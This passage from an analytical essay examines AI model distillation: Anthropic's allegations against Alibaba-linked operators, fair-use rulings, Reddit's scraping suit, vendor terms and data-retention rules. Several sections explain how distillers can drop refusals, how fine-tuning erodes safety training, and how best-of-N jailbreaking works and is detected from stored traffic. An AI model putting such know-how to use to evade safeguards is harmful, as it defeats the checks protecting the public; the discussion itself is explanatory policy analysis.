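Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reported that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The total averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and exceeds that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out long tasks.

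Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Several news organisations saw the letter or reported on it, which establishes what Anthropic alleged, but none of the reports describes an independent check of the account data.

The campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so Alibaba cannot have distilled that model in the period the letter covers. Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, the restricted forerunner of Mythos 5. But Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Unless the operators had access to it, they were distilling weaker models, and could have approached its abilities only by combining what they distilled with their own work.

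China's Ministry of Commerce came closest to giving an official answer later in the summer, when it responded to accusations in a different case. American officials had accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), a page from a Georgetown University research centre, summarises the ministry's statement. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Both claims could be true if Chinese companies distil only their own models or each other's. The summary gives no evidence for the denial, so the public has two conflicting, unverified accounts, though Anthropic's is much more detailed.

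### Whether safety survives copying

Anthropic's main public argument against distillation is that a copy of Claude would have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In the February post, it gave biological weapons and cyberattacks as examples of the misuse those safeguards are meant to prevent. It added that the danger would multiply if a developer released the copy openly, because no government could then control who used it.

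Some of Fable 5's safeguards, including its classifiers, monitoring and account closures, operate on Anthropic's systems, separately from the model. A student model trained on Claude's answers necessarily lacks these safeguards, however closely it imitates the answers.

The refusals Anthropic trains into the model are a harder case, because a student model could learn them by example. If a distiller's data included thousands of dangerous requests with Claude's refusals, the student would probably learn to refuse too. But a distiller looking for coding skill has no reason to collect refusals and can delete any that turn up. DeepSeek's alleged interest in censorship shows the same freedom to copy only the behaviour a distiller wants and add its own.

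Claude's caution could conceivably pass to the student through answers on unrelated subjects. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and undesirable traits spread in the same way. But the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A Chinese developer training its own model on code written by Claude would be using a different base model, so it shouldn't expect that model to inherit Claude's caution by accident.

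Distillation may even weaken the student's existing safety training. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions.

The research therefore supports Anthropic's prediction that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. It gives less support to the unqualified claim elsewhere in the post that such models "lack necessary safeguards", because a developer can add its own after distilling, as it would for a model trained from scratch. The danger depends on what the distilled model can do and how careful its developer is. A model that sorts compliance questions can't help anyone build a weapon, even without safeguards, so this argument gives Anthropic no reason to restrict the bank.

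### How much ability a student gains

Anthropic's warning also assumes that distillation transfers a lot of ability. The best public evidence that it can comes from DeepSeek, one of the companies Anthropic accused. In January 2025, a year before the accusations, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper about its reasoning model of the same name. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, using only text. It also trained a base model the same size as one of these by trial and error, without a teacher model.

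| Model | AIME 2024 mathematics | GPQA Diamond science |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same size, trained without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

In mathematics, the student approached its teacher's performance and did far better than the model that had learned alone. In science, where factual knowledge matters more, it remained further behind its teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

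These results suggest that Anthropic is right to take the threat seriously. If 800,000 good examples can teach a student model this much, 28.8 million exchanges could plausibly teach it a great deal, although many of them might be useless for training. However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could read all of R1's reasoning, whereas Claude's customers can't read all of Claude's. Mathematics also suits the method, because a developer can check each answer and discard the wrong ones before training. An exam score doesn't show whether the student could manage a long software project, the skill that Alibaba's operators allegedly wanted.

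### Export controls and national security

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The limits are meant to preserve America's lead in AI, but a company that can copy American models needs fewer chips to catch up. Anthropic adds that observers who don't know about the copying see good Chinese models and wrongly conclude that the limits have failed. It also fears that authoritarian governments would use such models for surveillance, disinformation and hacking.

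Two of Anthropic's claims are in tension. It says that distillation gives a competitor powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost, but also that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls would limit it. A distiller needs chips to train the student, but the teacher's answers come from computers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and fine-tuning a fairly small model on 800,000 of those answers takes far less computing than building a frontier model. Chip controls would do more to slow a developer that used Claude for grading and practice tasks, because the student would then have to make a great many attempts of its own.

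In the June letter, Anthropic asked Congress for tighter controls on China's access to American computing power. It also asked for clearer antitrust rules so that AI companies could share information about detecting distillation, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm citing the Financial Times. The antitrust request fits the problem better, because a company banned by one AI developer can move to another. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

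The national security argument, whatever its merits against Alibaba, is about who is doing the copying. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so national security explains why it would hunt for fraudulent accounts. It hardly explains why Anthropic would stop an American insurer from training a chatbot on answers the insurer had paid for.

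### Protecting the investment

Anthropic's commercial reason does cover the insurer. In the help article, Anthropic writes that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. It says other software providers also expect customers not to use their services to undermine them.

Rough arithmetic shows why Anthropic worries about distillation. It launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. At an assumed but reasonable average of 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 answers would cost a customer $200,000, plus a little for the prompts. That pays for running the model, but would cover only a tiny part of what a frontier developer spends on research and training. If the customer could then offer a model nearly as good for much less, Anthropic would have trouble recovering the rest.

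The Windows comparison in *Behold Mythos!* is weaker against this argument than against the limits on helping AI developers. A student model contains some of its teacher's abilities, whereas a word processor written on Windows competes with Microsoft's word processor without containing it.

The argument still depends on the student being able to substitute for its teacher. DeepSeek's students remained weaker than their teacher, and MiniMax's quick switch to a newly released Claude model suggests that copies may soon go out of date. A developer that keeps releasing better models can tolerate some copying, although it may have to release them faster than it would like.

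This reason matches Anthropic's rules better than the others it gives. The help article separates permitted from forbidden models by whether they compete with Anthropic, not by how much harm they could do if misused. A university that wanted to distil a general chatbot from Claude, test it thoroughly and give it strong safeguards would need Anthropic's written permission, and the article sets out no safety standard for getting it. If Anthropic were mainly concerned about lost safeguards, one would expect it to publish such a standard.

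## Is it inconsistent to rely on fair use and forbid distillation?

Anthropic's commercial objection to distillation is that others shouldn't use a company's expensive work to build a competing product. Authors and publishers say much the same about Anthropic. Nadella called the resemblance ironic, but the labs may have good reasons to treat the two cases differently.

### The steps of the argument

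Nadella put his complaint in one sentence. Spelled out, it seems to go like this:

1. AI labs trained their models on other people's work without permission.
2. They defend this as fair use.
3. A company that distils a model also learns from someone else's output without permission.
4. No difference between the two kinds of learning justifies treating them differently.
5. So a lab that forbids distillation imposes a rule on others that it rejects for itself.

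The labs wouldn't seriously dispute the first three premises, so the argument depends on premise 4.

Nadella accepted the labs' fair use defence and objected only to the asymmetry. A lab could remove it either by letting customers distil, as Nadella wants, or by asking authors for permission, as many of the authors suing AI companies want.

His phrase "public data" was also generous to Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books.

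### How judges decide what is fair

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh when someone has copied a protected work without permission:

- **Purpose:** why the copier used the work, including whether it was for profit and whether the use was "transformative", meaning that it added something new or served a different purpose.
- **Nature:** whether the work is creative, like a novel, or factual, like a directory. Creative works get more protection.
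- **Amount:** how much the copier took, given what the purpose required.
- **Market:** whether the use harms the market for the original, especially by providing a substitute.

Judges have no formula for combining the factors. They also assess each use separately, so a company can make fair use of a book in training and still infringe copyright by keeping a pirated copy.

Three American cases bear on Nadella's charge. This is how the judges assessed training in each:

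| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | Thomson Reuters v. Ross (appeal, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature | For the authors | For the authors | Slightly for Ross |
| Amount | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Market | For Anthropic | For Meta, for lack of evidence | For Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

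### The authors' cases against Anthropic and Meta

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train Claude on books it had legally bought, but could not build a library of pirated ones, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) recounts. Anthropic had bought print books, cut them up and scanned them. Alsup found the training highly transformative. The authors complained that Claude would help produce a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would do the same.

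Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, eight days after Nadella's essay, and overruled all 53 objections. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reported a claims rate of 91.3%. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

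Anthropic is paying because it took pirated copies, so the settlement doesn't establish that AI companies need a licence to train. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. Labs can cite that ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it.

The piracy weakens Anthropic's moral case against distillation more than its legal one. A customer that trains a model on answers it paid for obtained its material more honestly than Anthropic obtained those books. This doesn't apply to the operators who, according to Anthropic, used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

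Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta, in which 13 authors had sued Meta over how it trained its Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He thought a model could harm authors by filling the market with cheap competing works, even if it never reproduced their sentences, but these authors had presented no meaningful evidence of such harm. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time.

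The decision covered only those 13 authors. Chhabria did not rule on their separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

The two judges therefore disagreed about whether competition from a model's output, the kind of harm Anthropic fears from distillers, counts against the company that trained the model. Chhabria believed it does, which would weaken labs' claim to fair use but give them a better reason to object when someone trains a competitor on Claude. Alsup believed it doesn't, which would strengthen their claim to fair use but make it harder for them to call a distiller's competition unfair.

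### A competitor that learned from Westlaw

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, and the closest of the three to distillation. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use for research. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions.

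In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained its legal search engine. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". LegalEase and its subcontractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw's editors had linked to those headnotes.

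Ross's system thus learned the editors' judgement about which passage answers which question. In distillation terms, Westlaw was the teacher and Ross's search engine was the student, although people had produced the teacher's answers.

Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, because it used them only in training and its product displayed only court opinions, which anyone may copy. The judges agreed that this mattered slightly, but they also considered the training's purpose. Westlaw and Ross both helped lawyers find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

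In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) gives more of the court's reasoning. Ross compared itself with Google, which had lawfully scanned whole libraries to make books searchable. The court replied that Google's tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead people to buy them, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross could also have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that were free to use. Using the headnotes was quicker, but the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

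The appeals court was stricter about the amount Ross took than the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had been in 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* reports that Bibas counted both the nature of the copyrighted work and the amount taken in Ross's favour, the latter because Ross's product didn't show the headnotes to the public. The appeals judges instead considered whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had. Filters that stop a model from reproducing training text help a lab's defence under Bibas's approach, but may help much less under the appeals court's.

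The appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026, and its decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware but not in California, where the authors sued Anthropic and Meta. The judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers still expected the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, titled his post *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which favours broad access to knowledge, said in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the decision did fair use a disservice.

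The ruling gives Anthropic a principled answer to Nadella. A lab could consistently rely on fair use and object to distillation by arguing that it is fair to learn from a work to make something different, but not to make a substitute for it. Claude doesn't usually replace a particular novel, while a chatbot trained to imitate Claude is meant to replace Claude.

But the same standard can also be applied to the labs, which resemble Ross more than Google when a model's answer can replace the original work. Someone who asks Claude how to fix a tap may not visit the website where a plumber explained it, and a news summary can replace the article.

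The standard would also be hard to apply to distillation. Westlaw has one main purpose, legal research, but people use Claude for almost anything. If a bank trains a small model to sort compliance questions, that model does a task Claude could have done, so a strict judge might call even that model a substitute. A more sensible judge would probably look at the effect on the market. Anthropic would lose one customer's spending on one task to the bank's model, but it could lose many customers to a general chatbot sold to the public.

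### Why the labs rely on contracts

Anthropic probably couldn't sue a distiller for copyright infringement the way Thomson Reuters sued Ross, because American copyright protects only what humans create. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a person who only types prompts is not the author of what an AI system produces. Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. A person who substantially edits Claude's text, or arranges it in an original way, may own the copyright in that contribution. That person would normally be the customer, and Anthropic's terms assign customers any rights the company has in the outputs.

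Oddly, the law protects a headnote of a few lines because an editor chose the words, but it probably doesn't protect a 50-page report that Claude wrote alone.

Trade secret law doesn't protect Claude's answers well either. An answer sold to a customer is hardly secret, and federal law lets people discover trade secrets through reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Claude's hidden reasoning would be easier to protect. Using fraudulent accounts may break other laws, no matter what the account owners do with the answers.

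Anthropic relies mainly on its contract, which binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer posts a thousand of Claude's answers on a public website, a stranger who trains on them has made no agreement with Anthropic. A copyright owner could sue the stranger even without a contract.

Copyright law might also override the contract, which lawyers call preemption. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, states may not create rights equivalent to copyright, and contracts are mostly a matter of state law. Courts therefore ask whether a contract claim contains something extra that makes it more than a copyright claim under another name. They have given different answers:

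- In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a man bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings and put them online, although the licence limited buyers to non-commercial use. Copyright didn't protect the listings. An appeals court enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone.
- In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), another appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering. A buyer could sign away a freedom that fair use might otherwise have given.
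- In ML Genius v. Google (2022), a lyrics website accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A third appeals court threw the claim out as copyright in disguise.
- In X v. Bright Data (2024), Alsup, who a year later decided the Anthropic case, dismissed X's claims against a company that had scraped public posts. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and he thought it was trying to run a private copyright system of its own.

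Anthropic's ban on distillation looks most like the licence in ProCD. Its customers sign up, pay and accept the terms, which include a promise about how they use the answers. The best argument against the ban, drawn from Bright Data, is that Anthropic gives away its rights in the outputs and then tries to control their use through a standard contract with a vast number of people, which starts to look like a copyright that Congress never granted. Most courts would probably enforce the ban against a company that signed up and then built a rival chatbot. The outcome would be less certain for a university that trained a research model.

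The public dispute over distillation has taken place mostly in blog posts, letters to Congress and official accusations. In April 2025 the House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek had very likely used "unlawful" distillation to copy American models. A congressional committee can't decide whether something is unlawful, and a breach of contract isn't a crime. Anthropic's request to Congress in June 2026 for clearer antitrust rules and tighter controls suggests it didn't think its contract was enough.

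### Reddit's terms

The labs' main reply to Nadella also rests on the contract. Customers agreed not to train competing models, while authors published their work without getting any promise from readers. Fair use limits what a copyright owner can forbid but doesn't oblige anyone to supply material, so a lab can claim the freedom to learn from what it has lawfully obtained and still set conditions for its own customers.

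This argument has some merit, but it favours whoever can demand a promise. An author sells copies through shops and makes no agreement with the reader. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a publisher couldn't control a novel's resale price by printing a notice inside the cover. A line on the copyright page forbidding AI training would face a similar difficulty. Anthropic sells access through accounts, so it can make every user accept its terms first. Authors' failure to impose such terms doesn't show that they were content to have their books used for training.

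Websites are a better test because many of them did set terms. Reddit's user agreement restricts commercial use of its content without permission, and in 2024 the company licensed its data to Google and OpenAI. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in California, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts to train Claude. Reddit says Anthropic's bots returned to the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

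Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025 and argued that copyright law preempted most of Reddit's claims, including breach of contract. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic told the court that the rights Reddit asserted weren't "qualitatively different" from those that copyright protects.

On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic back to state court. She held that copyright law did not preempt the claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with contracts and unfair competition (Crowell & Moring, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*, 2026). She wrote that the claims arose partly from "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Reddit Gets Anthropic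 AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court*, 2026). Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) reported that she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement. But she was deciding only which court should hear the case, so Reddit still had to prove its allegations.

Anthropic was still making the argument on 12 August 2026, when its lawyers and Reddit's spent nearly two hours disputing preemption before Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). A demurrer is a request to dismiss claims before trial on the ground that they would fail even if the alleged facts were true.

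This case supports Nadella better than anything in his essay. Reddit and Anthropic both set terms restricting how others can use the material they make available. Anthropic says federal law prevents Reddit from enforcing its terms, but expects its own customers to comply with Anthropic's. If Anthropic's argument succeeded in its broadest form, a distiller could use it against Anthropic in court. But Thompson's ruling against Anthropic makes the ban on distillation look safer, since that ban is also a contractual limit on the purposes for which material can be used.

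Anthropic could point to two real differences. Its customers knowingly open accounts, whereas a bot can load a public web page without anyone at the company running it agreeing to terms. Reddit is also trying to control posts that its users wrote, and Anthropic could say that only those users have grounds to complain about copying. The second argument is awkward for Anthropic, because it doesn't own its customers' outputs either.

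Even if both distinctions hold up in court, they don't explain why Anthropic would ignore a website's clearly stated wishes, if it did. A company that wants others to respect its terms could respect theirs without a court order.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft forbid

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all published restrictions on distillation similar to Anthropic's. The versions used here date from 2023 and 2024, so the wording may have changed by the time Nadella wrote.

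| Company and document | Restriction on outputs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms of use, December 2024 | No developing models that compete with OpenAI |
| OpenAI, business terms, November 2023 | The same, with exceptions for models that classify or organise data for the customer's own use, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's models on its service |
| Google, general terms, May 2024 | No using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine-learning models |
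| Microsoft, consumer services agreement, September 2023 | No using its AI services, or data from them, to create, train or improve any other AI service |

OpenAI's business exceptions resemble the uses Anthropic permits in its help article. Both companies let a customer build a tool that sorts documents but not one that could replace the vendor's chatbot. In October 2024 OpenAI began offering a distillation service, which trains a smaller OpenAI model on the answers of a larger one. The customer gets a cheaper model but has to run it through OpenAI.

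Microsoft's consumer clause was broader than Anthropic's commercial one because it wasn't limited to competing services. Unless Microsoft had removed it by July 2026, the company was imposing the kind of "restrictive terms on distillation" that its chief executive found ironic. Nadella was writing about businesses, and a business customer's contract with Microsoft may allow more than a consumer's. But PPC Land pointed out that his essay announced no change to Microsoft's terms.

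Microsoft also distils another company's models, with permission. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft had built its own models from the ground up with "clean lineage", without learning from other models during their main development. He said it improved some of them at the very end by distilling from OpenAI's technology, which it could do because "we have all the OpenAI IP". Microsoft's agreement gave it a freedom that Nadella thinks every firm should have. This isn't hypocritical, but few of the businesses he was addressing could negotiate such a deal.

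Banning distillation is a business decision, and some developers allow it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its outputs. Meta banned the practice for Llama 2, then allowed it from Llama 3.1 in July 2024, provided that developers who distributed the resulting models put "Llama" at the start of the models' names. Both companies had already made their models free to download, so they had less revenue to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI.

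### Law, fairness and policy

In law, a lab can rely on fair use and forbid distillation without contradicting itself. Fair use is a defense to a copyright claim, while a ban on distillation depends on a contract. A judge could accept that Anthropic lawfully trained on books it had bought and also hold a customer to its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic has a problem only when it argues that copyright law overrides Reddit's contract. Even then, it could win on the narrower ground that it never agreed to Reddit's terms, which would not affect its own contracts.

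Whether Anthropic is being fair depends on whether it would accept its own rule if others applied it to Anthropic. Its most defensible principle is that people may learn from one another's work but should not use it to make a substitute. Most people could accept that, including many authors. The principle justifies banning a cloned chatbot and is compatible with training on a novel that Anthropic paid for. It doesn't justify stopping a bank from training an internal assistant when Claude itself answers questions that would otherwise have sent readers to the websites it learned from.

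Nadella's charge is therefore strongest in the case of websites like Reddit that asked labs not to take their content, and of the pirated books, which Anthropic had no right to take regardless of how it used them. It is weak in the case of the operators accused of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, since few people who defend fair use would defend that. The other labs with similar terms are open to the same criticism to the extent that they trained on material whose owners had objected.

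Whether a lab is hypocritical to forbid distillation is a separate question from whether the policy is good. On the policy itself, Nadella argues that if learning flows only one way, "economic value converges toward the owners of the learning infrastructure". He offers no measurement of this effect, though it is plausible for a company that spends years correcting a model's answers and then can't use them to train a replacement. But unrestricted copying could discourage developers from paying to develop new models, which would eventually leave customers with fewer good ones to learn from.

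Patents deal with a similar conflict by expiring. A lab's ban could expire too, letting competitors train on a model's answers a year, say, after its release. Meanwhile, customers could train models for their own internal use. If copies go out of date as quickly as MiniMax's behaviour suggested, the lab might lose fairly little. This wouldn't satisfy Anthropic's safety objection, because a year-old model can still be dangerous. The lab would have to keep the ban in some areas, such as hacking and biology, and explain why a customer's compliance questions don't belong among them.

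## Learning from customers' data, and what Microsoft stands to gain

Nadella's essay also accuses AI labs of learning from the companies that pay them. By his account, a company that isn't allowed to train a model on Claude's answers could be helping to train Claude whenever its staff correct a mistake. He bases this complaint on an old problem in economics.

### Arrow's paradox, reversed

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a paper on why private companies invest too little in invention. One reason he gave is that information is hard to sell. Suppose an engineer has worked out how to cut a factory's fuel bill by a tenth. The factory's owner can't tell what the idea is worth until the engineer explains it, and then has no need to pay for it. Arrow discussed patents as a theoretical fix, because an inventor with a patent can describe an invention without giving it away.

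Nadella argued that the buyer is in the engineer's position. A company has to reveal how it operates to get useful work from an AI model, and the work improves as it reveals more. Companies "pay for intelligence twice", he wrote, first with money and then with know-how. He called this the reverse information paradox and thought it needed an equivalent of the patent. PPC Land pointed out that he cited no research measuring how much knowledge companies lose this way.

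The analogy is weak because the factory's owner can use the engineer's idea straight away, while an AI company gains little from an insurer's rules for judging claims until it takes a further step, such as training a model on them. A contract can forbid that step, and companies have long shared secrets with outside lawyers and consultants on similar terms. The seriousness of the problem Nadella describes therefore depends on what the labs' contracts allow and whether the labs keep to them.

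### From a correction to the next model

Of all the exhaust a company produces, Nadella worried most about corrections. Suppose an insurer's employee asks Claude whether a policy covers a damaged kitchen floor, and Claude says it does. The employee replies that the insurer treats any leak lasting more than two weeks as wear and tear, and Claude rewrites its answer. Several things would have to happen before that correction could help a rival insurer:

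1. The correction reaches the computers that run Claude. This always happens, because Claude couldn't use it otherwise. Claude takes it into account for the rest of the conversation, but the underlying model doesn't change.
2. Anthropic stores the conversation, which it normally does for a limited time.
3. Anthropic selects the conversation as training material.
4. Training changes the model. Anthropic could use the corrected answer as an example to imitate, or the first answer as a mistake to avoid. A single conversation would usually have very little effect.
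5. The rival asks the new model a similar question and gets a better answer.

The general lesson that insurers distinguish sudden leaks from slow ones is the most likely to get through all this. The model would probably not retain this insurer's two-week cutoff unless many employees had typed the same rule. Nadella makes roughly this point when he describes knowledge leaking "correction by correction".

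A fix has a lasting effect on the model only if the developer trains on the conversation. The Next Web's explanation of the essay, that every fix teaches the model, therefore depends on that training.

### What Anthropic's terms allow

Anthropic has ruled out that step for most businesses. According to its *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content is whatever the customer submits and Claude replies, so it includes prompts and corrections. The contract also makes this content the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations.

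A business can waive this protection. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme that lets an organisation share its sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, for purposes that include training. The setting covers everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic informs them all. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves the programme sooner.

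An employee can also give up the protection by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Anthropic then stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it, according to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic first removes the link to the user and the customer. It also leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes text pasted into the chat.

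People are most likely to press thumbs-down when Claude has got something wrong, so the button collects the kind of conversation Nadella worries about. An administrator at the insurer can switch it off, but otherwise each employee decides whether to share a conversation this way.

Anthropic treats personal accounts differently. In August 2025 it began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. It stores conversations for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not. Under the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user declined.

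| Account and situation | Usual storage | Training allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Business, ordinary API use | Up to 30 days | No |
| Business, flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years | No |
| Business, employee clicks a feedback button | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Business, Development Partner Program | Up to 2 years | Yes, Claude Code sessions |
| Personal, user agrees to training | 5 years | Yes |
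| Personal, user declines | 30 days | Only flagged chats, for safety models |

The storage periods for businesses come mostly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Under the same policy, Anthropic keeps the scores that safety classifiers give to flagged chats for up to seven years. If a product saves conversations, as Claude for Work does, Anthropic keeps each conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days.

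As the second row shows, Anthropic may hold a flagged business conversation for two years without being allowed to train on it. Storing the conversation doesn't make Claude any better at the insurer's work, but a company might still object because someone could steal the data or a court could order Anthropic to hand it over.

The type of account determines whether consumer or business rules apply, even when the work is for a business. A freelancer who uses Claude Code on a Pro plan to write a client's software falls under the consumer rules, and so does an employee who pastes a company spreadsheet into a personal account. Nadella's warning applies much more to these people than to a bank with a commercial contract.

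Nadella's claim that labs reserve the right to learn from customers is mostly wrong about Anthropic's treatment of businesses, the customers he was addressing, though it does apply to individuals who agree to let Anthropic train on their data. He was writing about model providers in general, and other providers' terms may differ.

He could argue more convincingly that a business has to trust these promises without being able to check them. An insurer, for example, can't inspect Anthropic's training data. If Anthropic broke its promises, the standard contract would exclude compensation for lost profits and limit most damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That could be a tiny part of the loss for a company whose secret method had leaked. Anthropic can also change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, although not retroactively. Large customers may negotiate better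 terms, but a small firm probably has to accept the contract as written.

Anthropic can also learn from customers without training on their conversations. For instance, it says it uses stored Fable 5 traffic to find mistaken blocks, and it may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics where a contract permits. A lab could use such statistics to learn which kinds of work its customers value most, and the ban on training would not stop it from building a product for that work.

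### Thirty days of Fable 5 traffic

Until June 2026, some businesses had zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. These businesses didn't have to rely on Anthropic's promises about stored data. Anthropic withdrew the option with Fable 5.

From 9 June, Anthropic required everything that went into or came out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this changed nothing for people on personal plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected organisations that had arranged for no storage, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Under Anthropic's terms, the rule overrode any earlier commitment to zero retention. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, states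 that "there is no opt-out." Customers could keep the old arrangement only by staying with older models.

Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance, 300 of them would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A classifier that checked each prompt separately, with none of them stored, might treat each as an isolated oddity, but the pattern is obvious when the whole series is stored.

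By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and their access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic said that retained data would stay inside Amazon's cloud for Amazon Bedrock customers and inside Google's for Agent Platform customers, but in the same document it gave no such assurance for Microsoft's Foundry. Foundry customers with zero retention had to set up a separate Azure subscription to use Fable 5.

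### Microsoft's limit on its own staff

The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to businesses through Foundry and GitHub Copilot when it restricted its own employees' use of the model. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, told its customers that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models it offered, needed data retention to run Anthropic's safety classifiers (GitHub, 2026).

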